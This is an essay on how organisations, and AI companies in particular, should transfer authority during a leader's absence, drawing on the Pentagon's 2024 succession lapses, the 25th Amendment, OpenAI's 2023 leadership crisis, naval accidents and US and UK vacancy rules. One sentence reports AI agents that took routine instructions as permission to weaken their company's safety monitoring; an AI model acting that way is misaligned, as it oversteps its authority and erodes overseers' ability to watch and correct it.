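The same test missed other problems. Witnesses said the secure device was not in the ambulance during the 38-minute ride to the hospital, but staff did not treat this as a loss of contact because they could have stopped the vehicle. Drugs that Austin received on the morning of January 2 could have affected his thinking. On January 6 and 8 he had working phones nearby but was sedated, and he was advised in writing to avoid anything that required an unimpaired mind for 24 hours. Nobody considered a transfer on either day.

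In May 2024, the Pentagon issued a new directive requiring drivers, bodyguards and office staff to report a medical concern involving the secretary's "potential or actual incapacitation" if it leads to a hospital visit. The DoD Office of Inspector General thought this still left too much to judgment, since a bodyguard may hesitate to call a boss incapacitated when the boss is awake and giving instructions. It recommended considering triggers that anyone can recognise, such as an emergency call, an ambulance ride or a hospital admission.

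An event can either transfer authority automatically or only oblige somebody to consider a transfer. Automatic transfer is faster and spares colleagues an awkward conversation, but if every hospital admission triggered it, an executive with a broken finger would lose authority. A company could make transfer automatic for general anaesthesia and sedation, with a fixed recovery period afterwards, and require a decision on whether to transfer authority within an hour of any emergency admission. It also needs a trigger for a leader who cannot be reached, such as no answer on two separate channels for a set time while a decision is pending.

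When a leader withdraws gradually, no single event, such as a medical emergency, marks the start of the absence. A company would have to detect it by counting something, such as consecutive release reviews at which someone else stood in for the leader. After three, the board could ask the leader either to resume the work or to delegate it formally.

A low threshold for transferring authority is easier to accept when transfers are frequent, because one more does not reveal that anybody is ill. Austin's office made 34 transfers between January 2021 and his hospital stay in January 2024, about one a month, some of them for absences as ordinary as travel. But frequent transfers can also lead staff to treat an unusual one as routine. The Department of Defense found that staff handled the intensive care transfer as they had handled earlier ones, even though this time the secretary could not tell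 them when he would be back.

### Who declares the absence

Lieutenant General Ronald Clark, Austin's senior military assistant, first told investigators that he had made the decision to transfer authority. In a second interview he said it was not a decision but a "trigger" that the staff had recognised together. Even if a rule makes the transfer automatic once a condition is met, someone has to judge whether it has been met, and a reviewer will want to know who did.

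The 25th Amendment to the US Constitution contains the two basic designs for handing over authority. Under Section 3, the president declares in writing that he or she is unable to do the job, and the vice president becomes acting president until the president declares in writing that he or she can resume. The Congressional Research Service (2021) counted three uses, all while a president was under anaesthetic. Ronald Reagan used it informally in 1985, and George W. Bush used it formally in 2002 and 2007. Joe Biden also used it formally in November 2021, for a colonoscopy.

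Section 4 covers presidents who can't or won't make the declaration. The vice president and a majority of the cabinet write to the leaders of both houses of Congress, and the vice president immediately takes over as acting president. Nobody has ever used Section 4, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment*. That was still true when critics of Donald Trump demanded its use in 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *What Is the 25th Amendment?*.

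The first design is quick and requires no accusation, so it suits planned surgery. It fails when a leader is unconscious, confused or unwilling to step aside. The second covers those cases, but colleagues have to publicly declare their boss unfit. Section 4 has never been used since its ratification in 1967, perhaps because it has rarely been needed, or because the threshold is so high that people find other ways to cope. An organisation needs both designs, but the second will probably be used too late unless invoking it is less dramatic than invoking Section 4.

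The choice of people matters as much as the number of signatures. Section 4 requires the vice president's agreement, so the cabinet can't force power on an unwilling deputy. But a very loyal deputy can block a declaration that everyone else supports. Cabinet members also owe their jobs to the president. The amendment allows Congress to replace the cabinet in this role with another body, though the vice president would still have to agree. House Judiciary Committee Democrats have proposed a non-partisan commission of 17 members.

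The Pentagon's 2024 directive lets the deputy confirm that the secretary is unable to serve, after consulting the department's general counsel. This is fast, but it means the deputy decides whether they themselves take over. If anyone doubts the secretary's fitness, the deputy must take the question to the president.

Most senior executives of an AI company, like members of a cabinet, report to the person they would have to declare absent, whereas independent directors do not. In one workable arrangement, the general counsel would collect the facts and one independent director could declare an absence for 24 hours, with a second needed to extend it. Nobody on the list of deputies should take part. The first declaration can be easy to make because it expires soon, but a longer one needs more agreement because a mistake would do more harm. The company should also check that it can reach two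 independent directors on a Sunday night.

Doctors can supply evidence without making the decision. On January 2, Austin's aide phoned his primary physician, who advised transferring authority because Austin was unlikely to be able to give "full attention" to a military emergency. The doctor did not disclose a diagnosis. He had treated previous secretaries but had never been asked for such advice. The DoD Office of Inspector General recommended that the Pentagon consider having senior officials authorise limited medical disclosures in advance. A chief executive could sign a similar consent allowing a named doctor to say only whether the executive is fit to make a major decision that day.

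### The ranked list of deputies

The technical specifications attached to US nuclear plants' operating licences include rules on succession. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's standard wording, the plant manager "shall delegate in writing the succession" to their responsibility during an absence. The shift supervisor holds the "control room command function", and another licensed operator must take it over whenever the supervisor leaves the room. While the reactor is running, that operator must hold a senior operator's licence.

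The manager can name anyone to take over responsibility for the plant, but only someone who has already qualified can take over minute-to-minute command. An AI company similarly has one person who approves releases and another who is on duty when a training run does something alarming. It may need a separate list of stand-ins for each job, since the best stand-in for the approver could be a senior executive who has never operated the controls that stop a run.

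The list can name offices or people. The president's order of succession for the defence secretary mostly ranks offices, starting with the deputy and then the heads of the army, navy and air force in the order of their appointment. A list of offices still works when someone resigns, but it can give authority to a newcomer, so the order skips anyone who holds a listed post only in an acting capacity. A list of named people can reflect who understands the evidence on a model's safety, but it goes out of date quickly at a company that reorganises as often as OpenAI did in 2026. Pentagon staff combine the two approaches by updating a roster of names and phone numbers every month.

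One deputy isn't enough. A Congressional Research Service note on the 25th Amendment cites a law school clinic's list of cases the amendment doesn't cover, including one in which both the president and vice president are incapacitated. If each of three deputies is independently unavailable on one working day in ten, all three will be unavailable on one working day in a thousand, or about once every four years. But the same conference, flight or flu can make all three unavailable at once, so the list of deputies should include somebody who works in another place and doesn't travel with the others.

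Some organisations divide an absent leader's work among several people, as OpenAI did during Fidji Simo's medical leave. This puts each task with someone who knows it, but decisions that involve more than one task still need one person in charge. A release usually involves product, security and safety, so a company that splits the job should list by name the one person who decides on releases.

### What the deputy agrees to

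Clark described the transfer as asking Hicks whether she could receive the authorities and assume the duties. That is the right question, but she answered it without knowing why she was taking over or that she was now acting secretary. It would be better for the deputy to accept by repeating back when the authority starts, what it covers, why the leader is away, when it ends and who comes next on the list. If the deputy didn't answer within a set time, the question would go to the next person.

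A deputy can also accept the title but be unwilling to take over. OpenAI's interim leadership in November 2023 is the clearest AI example, although it followed a dismissal, not an illness. On November 16, four directors signed a document removing Sam Altman as chief executive and naming Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as his interim replacement. The board announced the decision the next day, saying that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, Murati was working to bring him back.

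*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes testimony and exhibits from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which are the source of much of what is known about this. Between Sunday evening and Monday morning, Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages about whether he could return. In one, Altman asked whether a director knew that Murati had rehired him, and she said yes. She told Microsoft's chief technology officer that they were close to getting the board to resign. By then the directors had decided to replace her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

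Helen Toner, one of the directors, testified that Murati's concerns had contributed materially to the decision to remove Altman. Murati then said she didn't want to be interim chief unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati was the person who could do that, by telling her team what she had told the directors, but didn't realize it. Field reports that Toner described Murati as waiting to see how events would turn out when she could determine the outcome herself.

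Murati stood by her criticisms of Altman, testifying that he told different people opposite things and had at times deceived her (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). But she said her concerns were entirely about management, and she supported his return because she feared the company would become unstable without him, according to The Free Press Journal. Murati's name came first on a letter in which more than 750 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. They wrote that the board's handling of Altman's removal had jeopardised their work, and that replacing Murati after two days was against the company's interests. Altman returned five days after his removal, and most of the directors who had voted him out left the board.

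These accounts can both be true. Murati could honestly have thought both that Altman managed badly and that removing him in this way would destroy the company. On either account, the board's mistake was to rely on a deputy whose support depended on a condition it expected her to fulfil. Before signing, the board could have asked her whether she would defend the decision to staff the next morning, and what she would do if they rebelled. Asking would have risked a leak, which is a serious concern when directors are planning to dismiss a chief executive.

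A deputy for a sick leader carries out that leader's policy, but an interim chief appointed by the board after a dismissal has to carry out the board's policy. A colleague loyal to the leader may be an excellent deputy and still be unable to do the interim job. Boards therefore shouldn't assume that the person first in line to cover an illness will also serve after a removal. Shear had the independence that Murati lacked, but he came from outside when hundreds of employees were ready to leave, and his independence did not win their trust.

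### Notice and the written record

Notice of the handover has to reach the people who take orders from the leader, the people who can overrule the deputy, and the next person in the line of succession. At an AI company, these people would include the safety advisers who send recommendations to the leader, the security staff on duty, and the board. They may also include any regulator or outside tester who deals directly with the leader.

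The people notified need to know when the transfer began, who the deputy is and why the leader is absent. Magsamen's memo of January 8, 2024 required the Pentagon to give a reason, which could be as general as "routine medical treatment" or being out of range of communications. A broad category protects most of a leader's privacy and still helps the deputy plan. A deputy can postpone most things if the leader is on a flight, but should probably cancel a holiday if the leader is in intensive care. Hicks had offered to change her plans, but she didn't know there was a reason to do so.

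Whether to tell the public is a separate decision. When Defense Secretary Robert Gates broke his shoulder in 2008, the Pentagon confirmed the injury the next day (Marine Corps Times, 2024). Under Austin, it took four days to make an announcement, which said that Hicks had been ready to exercise his powers "if required", although she had already been exercising them for three days. A company can keep an executive's health private, but it shouldn't suggest publicly that the executive made decisions that a deputy made.

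Every notice should have a named recipient who confirms receiving it. People wrongly believed for two days that the president's medical unit had informed the White House, because nobody had asked the White House for confirmation. Having several lists of whom to tell can be as bad as having none. Staff at the Pentagon's command centre told investigators that they relied on a single checklist, which covered a leader's incapacitation only if it involved serious injury. Two other official documents, which the staff did not know well, required a report. Recipients should also verify the notice by calling a number they already have, because an impostor could send an email saying that the chief executive is unconscious and that someone else can now approve a release.

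Brief transfers of authority test whether a notification rule is realistic. In June 2024, weeks after its new directive took effect, the Pentagon made two transfers for travel, one lasting an hour and the other 35 minutes. It told the White House but not Congress. The inspector general thought the directive required it to notify both, and the department disagreed. A company could avoid that dispute by always notifying the people who act on the leader's orders, and notifying a wider group only when the absence lasts more than a day.

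The written record can be one page. It should give the trigger, who declared the absence and on what evidence, the deputy's acceptance, the expected end, and who was notified and when. Memory is less reliable than a written record, even when people are honest. Austin went back to hospital on February 11 and later told investigators that he had ordered a transfer of authority in a 1:25 p.m. phone call. Other testimony and the staff's actions that day indicated that he ordered it at about 4:30. In January, his physician had written a memo within an hour of advising the transfer, because "something told me" that he might have to talk about it later.

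### Taking the authority back

For the December operation, Austin's staff set the length of the transfer beforehand, including time to recover. They had no such plan in January. Austin took his powers back on January 5 because he felt "able to function". He told investigators that he hadn't consulted his doctors, although Magsamen believed he had. Austin was under sedation on January 6. The 2024 directive still leaves the decision about when to resume power mainly to the secretary, who must first tell the acting secretary and the general counsel. The DoD Office of Inspector General recommended that the department consider requiring a medical assessment and a recovery period.

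Section 4 of the 25th Amendment has a fuller procedure for a disputed return. A president who declares that the inability has ended gets the powers back unless the vice president and cabinet object within four days. Congress then has 48 hours to assemble if it is not in session, and 21 days to decide. The Congressional Research Service describes these limits as a compromise. Keeping the president out takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Murrill explains in *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 1* that the drafters appear to have meant the vice president to remain in charge while Congress deliberates. Some of them also thought that a president who lost could try again any number of times.

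This procedure makes it easier for a president to return than for the cabinet to prevent it, which is sensible when the main danger is a deputy who refuses to give up authority. A company could apply the same principle much faster. The leader would state in writing that they are back, and the directors who declared the absence would have a day to object, with the deputy staying in charge until then. After a serious illness, a short note from the leader's doctor, given with the leader's consent, could settle most doubts.

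Planned absences need a fixed end too. On January 2 Austin's aide proposed a transfer of 24 hours with the option of another 24, which forced the staff to reconsider the question each day. When a transfer expires, a fresh declaration should be required, and if nobody makes one in time, the matter should go to the board, so that authority doesn't return automatically to someone who is still unconscious. When the leader does return, everyone who received the first notice should receive a second one with the exact time, so that it's clear whether the deputy or the leader was responsible for each decision.

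### Rehearsals and signs of trouble

At the time of Austin's illness, the Pentagon did not train people to take over. Wormuth knew that she was third in line but was unfamiliar with the process. Under the training plan of May 2024, the secretary, the deputy and the next nine officials in line receive a briefing within a week of taking up their posts. Their support staff discuss scenarios within two months, and everyone takes an annual refresher that includes lessons from the previous year's transfers. Participants sign a form certifying that they have reviewed the material. The DoD Office of Inspector General objected that the plan left out medical staff, and the doctors it interviewed had never heard of the directive.

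A signed form showing that someone has seen the training slides doesn't show that they can be reached outside working hours. Little is known about whether AI companies rehearse handovers, although OpenAI has given lower priority to the safety drills it once planned. A useful rehearsal would take about two hours and start without warning at an inconvenient time. The organiser tells the duty officer that an ambulance has taken the chief executive to hospital, and the chief executive takes no further part. Staff then have to find a director to declare the absence, reach a deputy, get the deputy's acceptance and send the notices, using only the documents and phone numbers they would have in a real emergency.

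The exercise should include some of the things that went wrong at the Pentagon. The first deputy could be on a plane. An aide could report that the leader feels fine and wants nobody told. Halfway through, somebody asks the deputy to approve a release, and the organiser checks whether the deputy knows which powers they hold. The exercise ends only when the leader has taken the authority back, since organisers can easily forget that step when people are eager to finish.

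Two measurements would be enough to compare one rehearsal with the next. One is the time from the first report to the deputy's acceptance. The other is whether ten people who should have received notice give the same answers when the organiser asks them separately who is in charge and since when. Any disagreement is a failure, even if the right person is making the decisions. In January 2024, Hicks, Brown and Wormuth would have given at least two different answers.

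Colleagues can look for the same trouble during a real absence. A deputy who asks when the leader "plans to take authorities back", as Hicks did on the second day, hasn't been given an end date. Aides who report the leader's wishes without speaking to them are guessing, and may in effect be running the office themselves. On January 3 one of Austin's assistants admitted in a text message that he hadn't talked to Austin at all.

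Two people giving orders is the most dangerous sign, because each can appear to have a good claim to authority. Over one weekend at OpenAI, Murati held the title of interim chief, the board was preparing to give it to Shear, and Altman was planning his return with the help of Murati and Microsoft. An employee who received an instruction about a model from any of them would have struggled to know whether to follow it. A company can tell its staff to ask for the latest written notice in that situation and obey the person it names. If there are two notices, or none, the employee should call the director responsible for declaring absences before acting.

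## Setting what the deputy may decide, must refer and may not decide

A written list of a deputy's powers prevents the kind of confusion that arose at the Pentagon over which powers Kathleen Hicks held. It also limits drift, as the cap did in the delegation model. The list should put every decision into one of three classes:

- **Deputy alone.** The deputy decides and records the decision.
- **Second approval.** The deputy decides only after a named colleague agrees, or after reaching the leader.
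- **Reserved.** The deputy may not take the decision alone, however long the absence lasts. It waits for the leader or goes to the board.

### Sorting decisions by what a mistake would cost

Three questions are enough to classify most decisions.

| Question | Deputy alone | Second approval | Reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| How bad could a wrong decision be? | Lost revenue, or a fault that staff can fix in days | Harm to people outside the company, but below its threshold for severe harm | Severe harm, as the company's safety framework defines it |
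| How much of the harm would remain after the leader reversed the decision? | Almost none | Some | Most |
| How far is the decision from existing policy? | The leader has already decided a nearly identical case | The policy covers the case but needs interpretation | The policy doesn't cover the case, or the decision would change the policy |

The strictest answer should determine the decision's class. Suppose a company instead scored each answer from 1 to 3 and took the average. Publishing the weights of a moderately capable model, under a policy that already allows it, might score 2 for severity, 3 for reversibility and 1 for distance. The average is 2, so the deputy could publish the weights with only one colleague's agreement, even though nobody can undo the release.

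A deputy can usually tighten a safeguard alone but needs agreement to loosen it, because too much caution is easier to undo than too little. But blocking an urgent security fix leaves users exposed, so a deputy should also need a second approval to do that.

Here is how an imaginary AI company might fill in its sheet. The numbers are illustrative.

| Decision | Class | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Minor update to a released model | Deputy alone | Same users and same safeguards. No dangerous-capability score more than 2 points above the last fully reviewed version. Otherwise, second approval. |
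| Release of a new frontier model | Reserved | The deputy may order more tests, delay or refuse. Only the leader or the board may approve. |
| Publication of a model's weights | Reserved | The leader and the board must both approve. |
| Loosened safeguard | Second approval | The head of safety must agree. At most 50 named customers for 14 days, and staff must be able to restore the safeguard within an hour. Reserved if the company relied on that safeguard when it approved the release. |
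| Wider internal use of a stronger model | Second approval | The head of security must agree. At most 100 more employees, with monitoring on and no access to the monitoring systems. Reserved if the model has reached the company's highest danger threshold. |
| Emergency shutdown | Deputy alone | The duty officer may also order it. Staff tell the leader or the board within an hour and keep all logs and weights. Restarting needs a second approval. |

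The first row compares each update with the last version that had a full review. If the company compared each update only with the one before, ten updates that each made the model one point more dangerous could all pass, leaving it ten points more dangerous than any version the reviewers had seen. The limits on customers and employees should likewise apply to the whole absence, or a deputy could approve 50 more customers each week.

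Under the shutdown row, staff must keep logs and weights even in an emergency, because deleting them is irreversible. Restarting is a separate decision because it brings back the danger, and by then there is usually time to consult somebody.

The second approver should not report to the deputy or to the team that wants the change. The sheet should also specify when the leader's agreement can replace the second approver's. A leader on a business trip can read the evidence and answer, but one recovering from surgery probably shouldn't.

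Decisions that aren't on the sheet should need a second approval by default. If the deputy and the second approver disagree about a decision's class, the stricter class should apply. It is better to keep the reserved list short and enforce it, because reserving everything important would give staff a reason to describe large changes as small ones.

The same limits must apply to AI agents acting on standing instructions, because OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

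### Standing instructions and the USS *Fitzgerald*

Ship captains leave standing orders that tell the officer running the bridge when to wake them. On June 17, 2017, the US Navy destroyer *Fitzgerald* collided with another ship after the officer running the bridge ignored such orders. A leader can likewise list the conditions under which a deputy must call.

*Collision between US Navy Destroyer Fitzgerald and Philippine-Flag Container Ship ACX Crystal* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2020) reports that on the night of the collision, the destroyer's captain left the bridge at about 11 p.m. and the second-in-command left half an hour later. The officer of the deck, who was then in charge of the bridge, had orders to call the captain about any ship due to pass within three nautical miles. She had to call when the ship was five miles away or 20 minutes from its closest point, whichever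 came first. According to Defense News, the captain's orders also required her to call whenever she was in doubt.

She called once, at 12:33 a.m., about a group of ships crossing the destroyer's path. Other ships later came within three miles, but she didn't call again. At about 1:08 she noticed two ships on radar, 12 miles away. When the nearer one, the container ship *ACX Crystal*, was about four miles off, her equipment predicted that it would pass three-quarters of a mile behind the destroyer. She was comfortable with that and planned to report it to the captain afterwards. A junior officer advised slowing down, but she thought that would make things worse. The destroyer and the *Crystal* collided at 1:30, killing seven sailors.

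The NTSB concluded that if the officer had called the captain, the captain would probably have made her act, which could have prevented the collision. But the investigators put the main blame on the bridge team for not keeping clear of the other ship. They also criticised poor communication on board, the captain's planning, and the Navy's oversight of training and fatigue. The officer had been awake since 4 a.m. the previous day, apart from a one-hour nap.

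An instruction to call when in doubt couldn't have helped the USS *Fitzgerald*'s officer of the deck while she was confident that the *ACX Crystal* would pass safely. Deputies who are unsure will often ask for help anyway, so a measurable condition for calling is most useful for those who are wrong but feel sure, provided that they obey it.

The three-mile condition had a weakness because someone had to calculate how close each ship would come. The two ships were approaching each other at about half a mile a minute, so the 20-minute mark fell at around 1:10, when they were roughly ten miles apart. The officer had trouble getting her equipment to track ships at long range and had no prediction until the *ACX Crystal* was much closer. An AI company can avoid this problem by having its test system alert the leader and the second approver directly, so a tired deputy doesn't have to work out whether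 a call is due.

Conditions that arise too often are also likely to be neglected. The destroyer was crossing busy shipping routes, where many ships could come within three miles in a night. The captain of the *ACX Crystal* had told his watch officer to keep one mile clear of other ships and to call if he couldn't. A company can count how many calls a draft condition would have produced if applied to the past three months of decisions. If it would have produced five a day, the leader should raise the threshold before going on leave, because otherwise the deputy will probably raise it informally.

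That night the *Fitzgerald*'s captain had doubled the distance the ship could stray from its planned route before the officer had to tell him, partly to get more sleep. He didn't change the order to call him about nearby ships, and nobody showed that his wish for sleep discouraged her from calling. But a leader who relaxes one condition for calling to get more rest should say plainly that the others still apply.

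The Diplomat's *US Navy Reports on Collisions in Pacific* (2017) describes the Navy's finding that the destroyer had already crossed ahead of three other ships at less than three miles that night, one at 650 yards, and that the officer had not reported any of them to the captain either. Navy Times' *Worse than you thought* (2019) reports that an internal Navy investigation found a wider pattern in which watch crews failed to follow standing orders and the ship's two most senior officers were often away from the bridge.

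The second-in-command told investigators that he didn't trust the officer of the deck, but he never told the captain, partly because he trusted the captain's opinion of her more than his own. He was comfortable with the team because an experienced colleague in the ship's combat information centre could back her up. That colleague described his involvement with the bridge as "somewhat limited". A second approval would have the same weakness if the approver didn't know that anyone was relying on them.

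For an AI company, a leader's call conditions might be:

- A test result crosses a danger threshold, or staff can't rule out that it has.
- A safety or security reviewer objects in writing.
- Monitoring of a released model fails for more than 30 minutes.
- An outside tester or a government agency asks for a delay.

Another employee could check afterwards whether each of these had happened, which would be much harder with an instruction like "call me if the tests look worrying". The deputy should call before acting, because the leader can't decide anything if the report comes afterwards. The sheet should also state what happens if nobody answers.

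### A decision the captain should have kept

The *Fitzgerald*'s captain gave clear instructions about when to call him, and his deputy ignored them. The captain of the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* delegated a decision he should have kept.

The tanker Exxon Valdez left Valdez, Alaska, on the evening of March 23, 1989, with about 1.26 million barrels of crude oil. To avoid floating ice, Captain Joseph Hazelwood took it out of its shipping lane on a course that led toward Bligh Reef. He left the bridge at about 11:53 p.m., according to the Alaska Oil Spill Commission (1990). That left the third mate, Gregory Cousins, as the only officer on the bridge, which broke company policy. Cousins had to turn the ship back through a gap of about 0.9 miles between the ice and the reef.

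Hazelwood told Cousins to begin the turn when a lighthouse was directly to the left. They didn't look at the chart together, according to UK P&I Club's *The Grounding of the Exxon Valdez*, a marine insurer's summary of the official investigation. The safety board's *Safety Recommendation* (NTSB, 1990) to the Coast Guard added that Hazelwood hadn't mentioned the autopilot was on. Cousins might have slept only five or six hours in the previous 24. He was also working past the end of his shift, having told his replacement to take his time (Los Angeles Times' *Series of Errors on Tanker Led to Spill, Panel Is Told*).

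Cousins began the turn too late. Unlike the *Fitzgerald*'s officer, he did call his captain. He first phoned Hazelwood to say that the ship was turning, which he believed it was. His second call, to report serious trouble, came too late to help, and he felt the first shock as it ended. The tanker spilled about 258,000 barrels.

The safety board found that alcohol had impaired Hazelwood's judgment, and that leaving Cousins in charge broke federal regulations and company policy. Hazelwood could leave Cousins in charge in open sea, but Cousins lacked the qualification required for the waters the ship was in. An AI company could likewise tie some of a deputy's limits to the stage of work. A deputy qualified to run ordinary operations might not be qualified to take over in the last week of a frontier model's safety review, so the leader should either stay for that week or hand the review to someone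 who has followed it from the start.

The Alaska Oil Spill Commission blamed the Exxon Valdez grounding not only on the captain's error but also on a gradual weakening of oversight over 12 years. At the Coast Guard's traffic centre in Valdez, for example, the manual let staff approve "minor" departures from the traffic rules and required them to refer other requests to the commanding officer. After the accident, the operations officer said that moving from one lane into the other was minor, but the commanding officer said that such requests from most tankers had to go to him or his second-in-command. The two men had understood "minor" differently. To avoid the same problem, a company should set a numerical limit on what counts as a minor update.

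### Detailed rules and the commander's intent

Even a good sheet will leave something out. Armies have long had this problem, because a detailed plan can go out of date soon after fighting starts. Under US Army doctrine, commanders therefore state their intent, a short account of an operation's purpose, its key tasks and the situation they want at the end. Subordinates use this to choose what to do when the plan no longer fits and they can't ask for new orders.

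The leader of an AI company might write: "Keep the current model running for the hospitals and security teams that depend on it. Don't widen anyone else's access. Don't do anything I can't undo within a day. If you must choose between a late launch and weaker monitoring, choose the late launch." The last sentence is the most useful because it settles in advance a conflict that "Be safe but keep moving" would leave to the deputy.

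Detailed rules suit dangers the leader can foresee and mistakes nobody can undo. They are also better than a statement of intent for a new deputy, or one whose preferences differ from the leader's, because someone else can check whether the deputy followed them. A deputy who likes launches can sincerely describe almost any launch as serving the company's purpose, so a statement of intent does little to restrain them.

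A statement of the leader's intent works better than rules when situations vary, delay is harmful and mistakes can be corrected, as when a deputy decides which customers to serve first after a shutdown. It can also help when the rules are out of date, as OpenAI's framework was in late August 2026. A few sentences from the leader about what the framework was meant to protect would have helped a deputy decide whether development had to stop.

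The two ship accidents suggest using both fixed limits and a statement of the leader's intent. Because the *Fitzgerald*'s officer presumably knew that her captain wanted to avoid other ships and thought she was doing so, a statement of intent would have added little. On the *Exxon Valdez*, Hazelwood told Cousins why to turn and where to begin, but apparently set no latest point by which the ship had to be turning. In a company, the sheet should set the limits, and the leader's intent should guide the deputy's choices within them. A deputy should never use the intent to justify making a reserved decision.

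Acting on a leader's intent also depends on shared experience, which armies build by training together. Before leaving, a leader can check for this by giving the deputy the evidence from three past decisions, without the outcomes, and asking what the deputy would have done. If the deputy's answers differ from the leader's, the two can discuss why. If they still disagree, the leader should move more decisions out of the class the deputy may decide.

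### Time limits and exclusive powers in US law

The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 limits who can temporarily fill most Senate-confirmed jobs in the executive branch, for how long, and with what powers. It applies when an official dies, resigns or becomes unable to do the job. The official's "first assistant" takes over automatically unless the president chooses someone else, who must already hold a Senate-confirmed post or be a senior employee who worked at the agency for at least 90 days in the year before the vacancy.

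An acting official can usually serve for 210 days from the start of the vacancy. The limit is longer at the start of a new presidency, and the official can also stay while the Senate considers a nominee. The limit doesn't apply when sickness caused the vacancy, perhaps because legislators expected a sick official to return. But a deputy's decisions can drift just as far during a long illness as during any other vacancy.

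The Act also protects functions that a statute or regulation gives to the office-holder alone. If someone without valid authority performs one of these functions, the action has no legal effect and nobody can ratify it later. Most duties are not exclusive, and a department head can often delegate them to another official, so an agency can keep working long after the limit on acting service has passed.

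In 2025 the Justice Department tested how much it could delegate as the administration tried to keep Alina Habba in charge of the US attorney's office in New Jersey. President Trump had chosen Habba, formerly his personal lawyer, as interim US attorney, the state's chief federal prosecutor, but the interim appointment could last only 120 days. According to the Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, Habba resigned and Attorney General Pam Bondi appointed her a "special attorney" with a letter authorising her to conduct any legal proceeding that a US attorney could. In the same order, Bondi named Habba first assistant, which the government said automatically made her acting US attorney.

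Federal district judge Matthew Brann ruled in August that Habba was not lawfully doing the job. Courthouse News quotes his warning that a president could use this method to fill the office for a whole term without the Senate's consent. On December 1, a three-judge appeals panel unanimously upheld her disqualification.

Roll Call's *Appeals court rules Alina Habba ineligible for US attorney* (2025) quotes two of the court's reasons. Habba had not been first assistant when the vacancy arose, and Trump had nominated her for the permanent job. Under the Act, a nominee generally can't fill the same job on an acting basis. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Defeat on NJ Prosecutor Pick Doesn’t Derail Criminal Cases* reports that this bar applied even though her nomination was no longer pending.

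The court also rejected the argument based on Bondi's letter. The judges said Bondi had tried to give Habba "the full panoply of powers of a U.S. Attorney", according to Washington Examiner's *Appeals court finds Alina Habba unlawfully served as top New Jersey prosecutor*. If a letter could do that, the Act's rules on eligibility and time would be optional, since any department head could give a barred person all the powers of the office without the title. The ruling leaves room for narrower delegations but doesn't make clear how many powers a department head can delegate before the delegation amounts to an appointment.

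The Volokh Conspiracy noted that this was the first appeals court decision on the administration's efforts to fill these jobs without the Senate. District courts had also ruled against acting US attorneys in Los Angeles, Nevada and Virginia, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Failed US Attorney Push to Haunt Future Administrations*. Habba resigned after the appeals court's decision. In January 2026 the Justice Department asked the full court to review it, and Habba said she would return if it was reversed (Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Asks Full Third Circuit to Allow Habba Appointment*, 2026).

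The ruling didn't necessarily undo the work of Habba's office. Bloomberg Government found that other prosecutors had also signed the office's recent indictments, and one law professor thought this could help the cases continue. Similarly, if an AI company's deputy turns out to have lacked authority, the company will find it easier to defend approvals that a properly authorised colleague also signed.

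### The British 12-week rule

In Britain, people normally need a regulator's approval to take the most senior jobs at banks and insurers. The 12-week rule lets someone without that approval cover for a senior manager whose absence is temporary or reasonably unforeseen. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises these firms, explains recent changes to the rule in its *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (PRA, 2026).

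Cover used to be limited to 12 weeks in any consecutive 12 months. If the firm needed a replacement, it had to find a candidate, apply and receive a decision within that time. Since April 24, 2026, it has only had to submit a complete application within 12 weeks. The regulators then have up to three months to decide, and the candidate can do the job until they do, according to HFW, a law firm.

The new rule therefore lets a temporary manager serve for about 25 weeks without approval. Several firms had asked for a limit of 24 to 26 weeks, mainly to give them longer to recruit. The PRA refused because it feared that a longer period would become normal and weaken succession planning. Firms can now keep a temporary manager for almost as long as they asked, but they still have only 12 weeks to choose a candidate. Decisions usually take less than three months. The median wait fell from 62 days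 in the winter of 2024–25 to 28 a year later, and at that pace a temporary manager would serve for about 16 weeks in total.

The regulators also applied the conduct rules for senior managers to anyone providing temporary cover. One respondent thought it unreasonable to judge interim managers by the same standard as permanent ones. The PRA replied that it already considers how long a person has been in the job when judging whether they took reasonable steps. Three other respondents argued that if temporary managers have to meet the same standard, firms should be able to give them the job's formal responsibilities. This concern is reasonable because it is unfair to hold a deputy accountable for something they had no power to change.

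The PRA plans to consider reducing the number of jobs that need advance approval, and the government has proposed a shorter deadline for the regulators' decisions (HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime*). As of April, the Financial Conduct Authority, the other regulator involved, expected to consult on its part of the second phase of reforms later in 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR Phase 1 reforms*, 2026).

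### What an AI company could copy

Before an absence begins, an AI company could decide who is eligible to serve as deputy, as the Vacancies Act does for first assistants. This would stop a group that wants a launch from installing a sympathetic deputy during the absence.

It could also forbid general letters of delegation. A letter that gives a deputy "all powers of the chief executive" would override the whole sheet, just as Bondi's letter would have overridden the limits in the Act. Any delegation should name the decisions it covers, and the deputy should not be able to pass reserved decisions to someone else.

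The bar on nominees is harder to copy, because the strongest candidate for the permanent job may also be the person who best understands the evidence. A company could let that person serve but require a second approval for every release decision until the board fills the job, because candidates have a reason to please the board.

The 210-day limit is too long for AI releases, since OpenAI went from its first warning about Astra to the model's release in four weeks. A company might let the deputy's sheet expire after two weeks unless an independent director renews it, with renewals allowed up to a total of 12 weeks. By then the board would have to appoint an acting leader or begin choosing a successor. These periods are judgments, not research findings. They should also apply to sick leave. During Fidji Simo's leave from OpenAI, a 12-week limit would have forced a decision about two weeks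 before she gave up the full-time job.

The company should add up a leader's absences over the previous 12 months, as the older British rule did for cover. Otherwise, a leader who returns for one day every two weeks could keep a deputy in charge indefinitely. The board should also know each time a deputy takes over. Before the British reforms, firms didn't have to tell the Financial Conduct Authority when they relied on the 12-week rule, according to *Client Briefing Note Phase 1 SMCR Changes* (2026).

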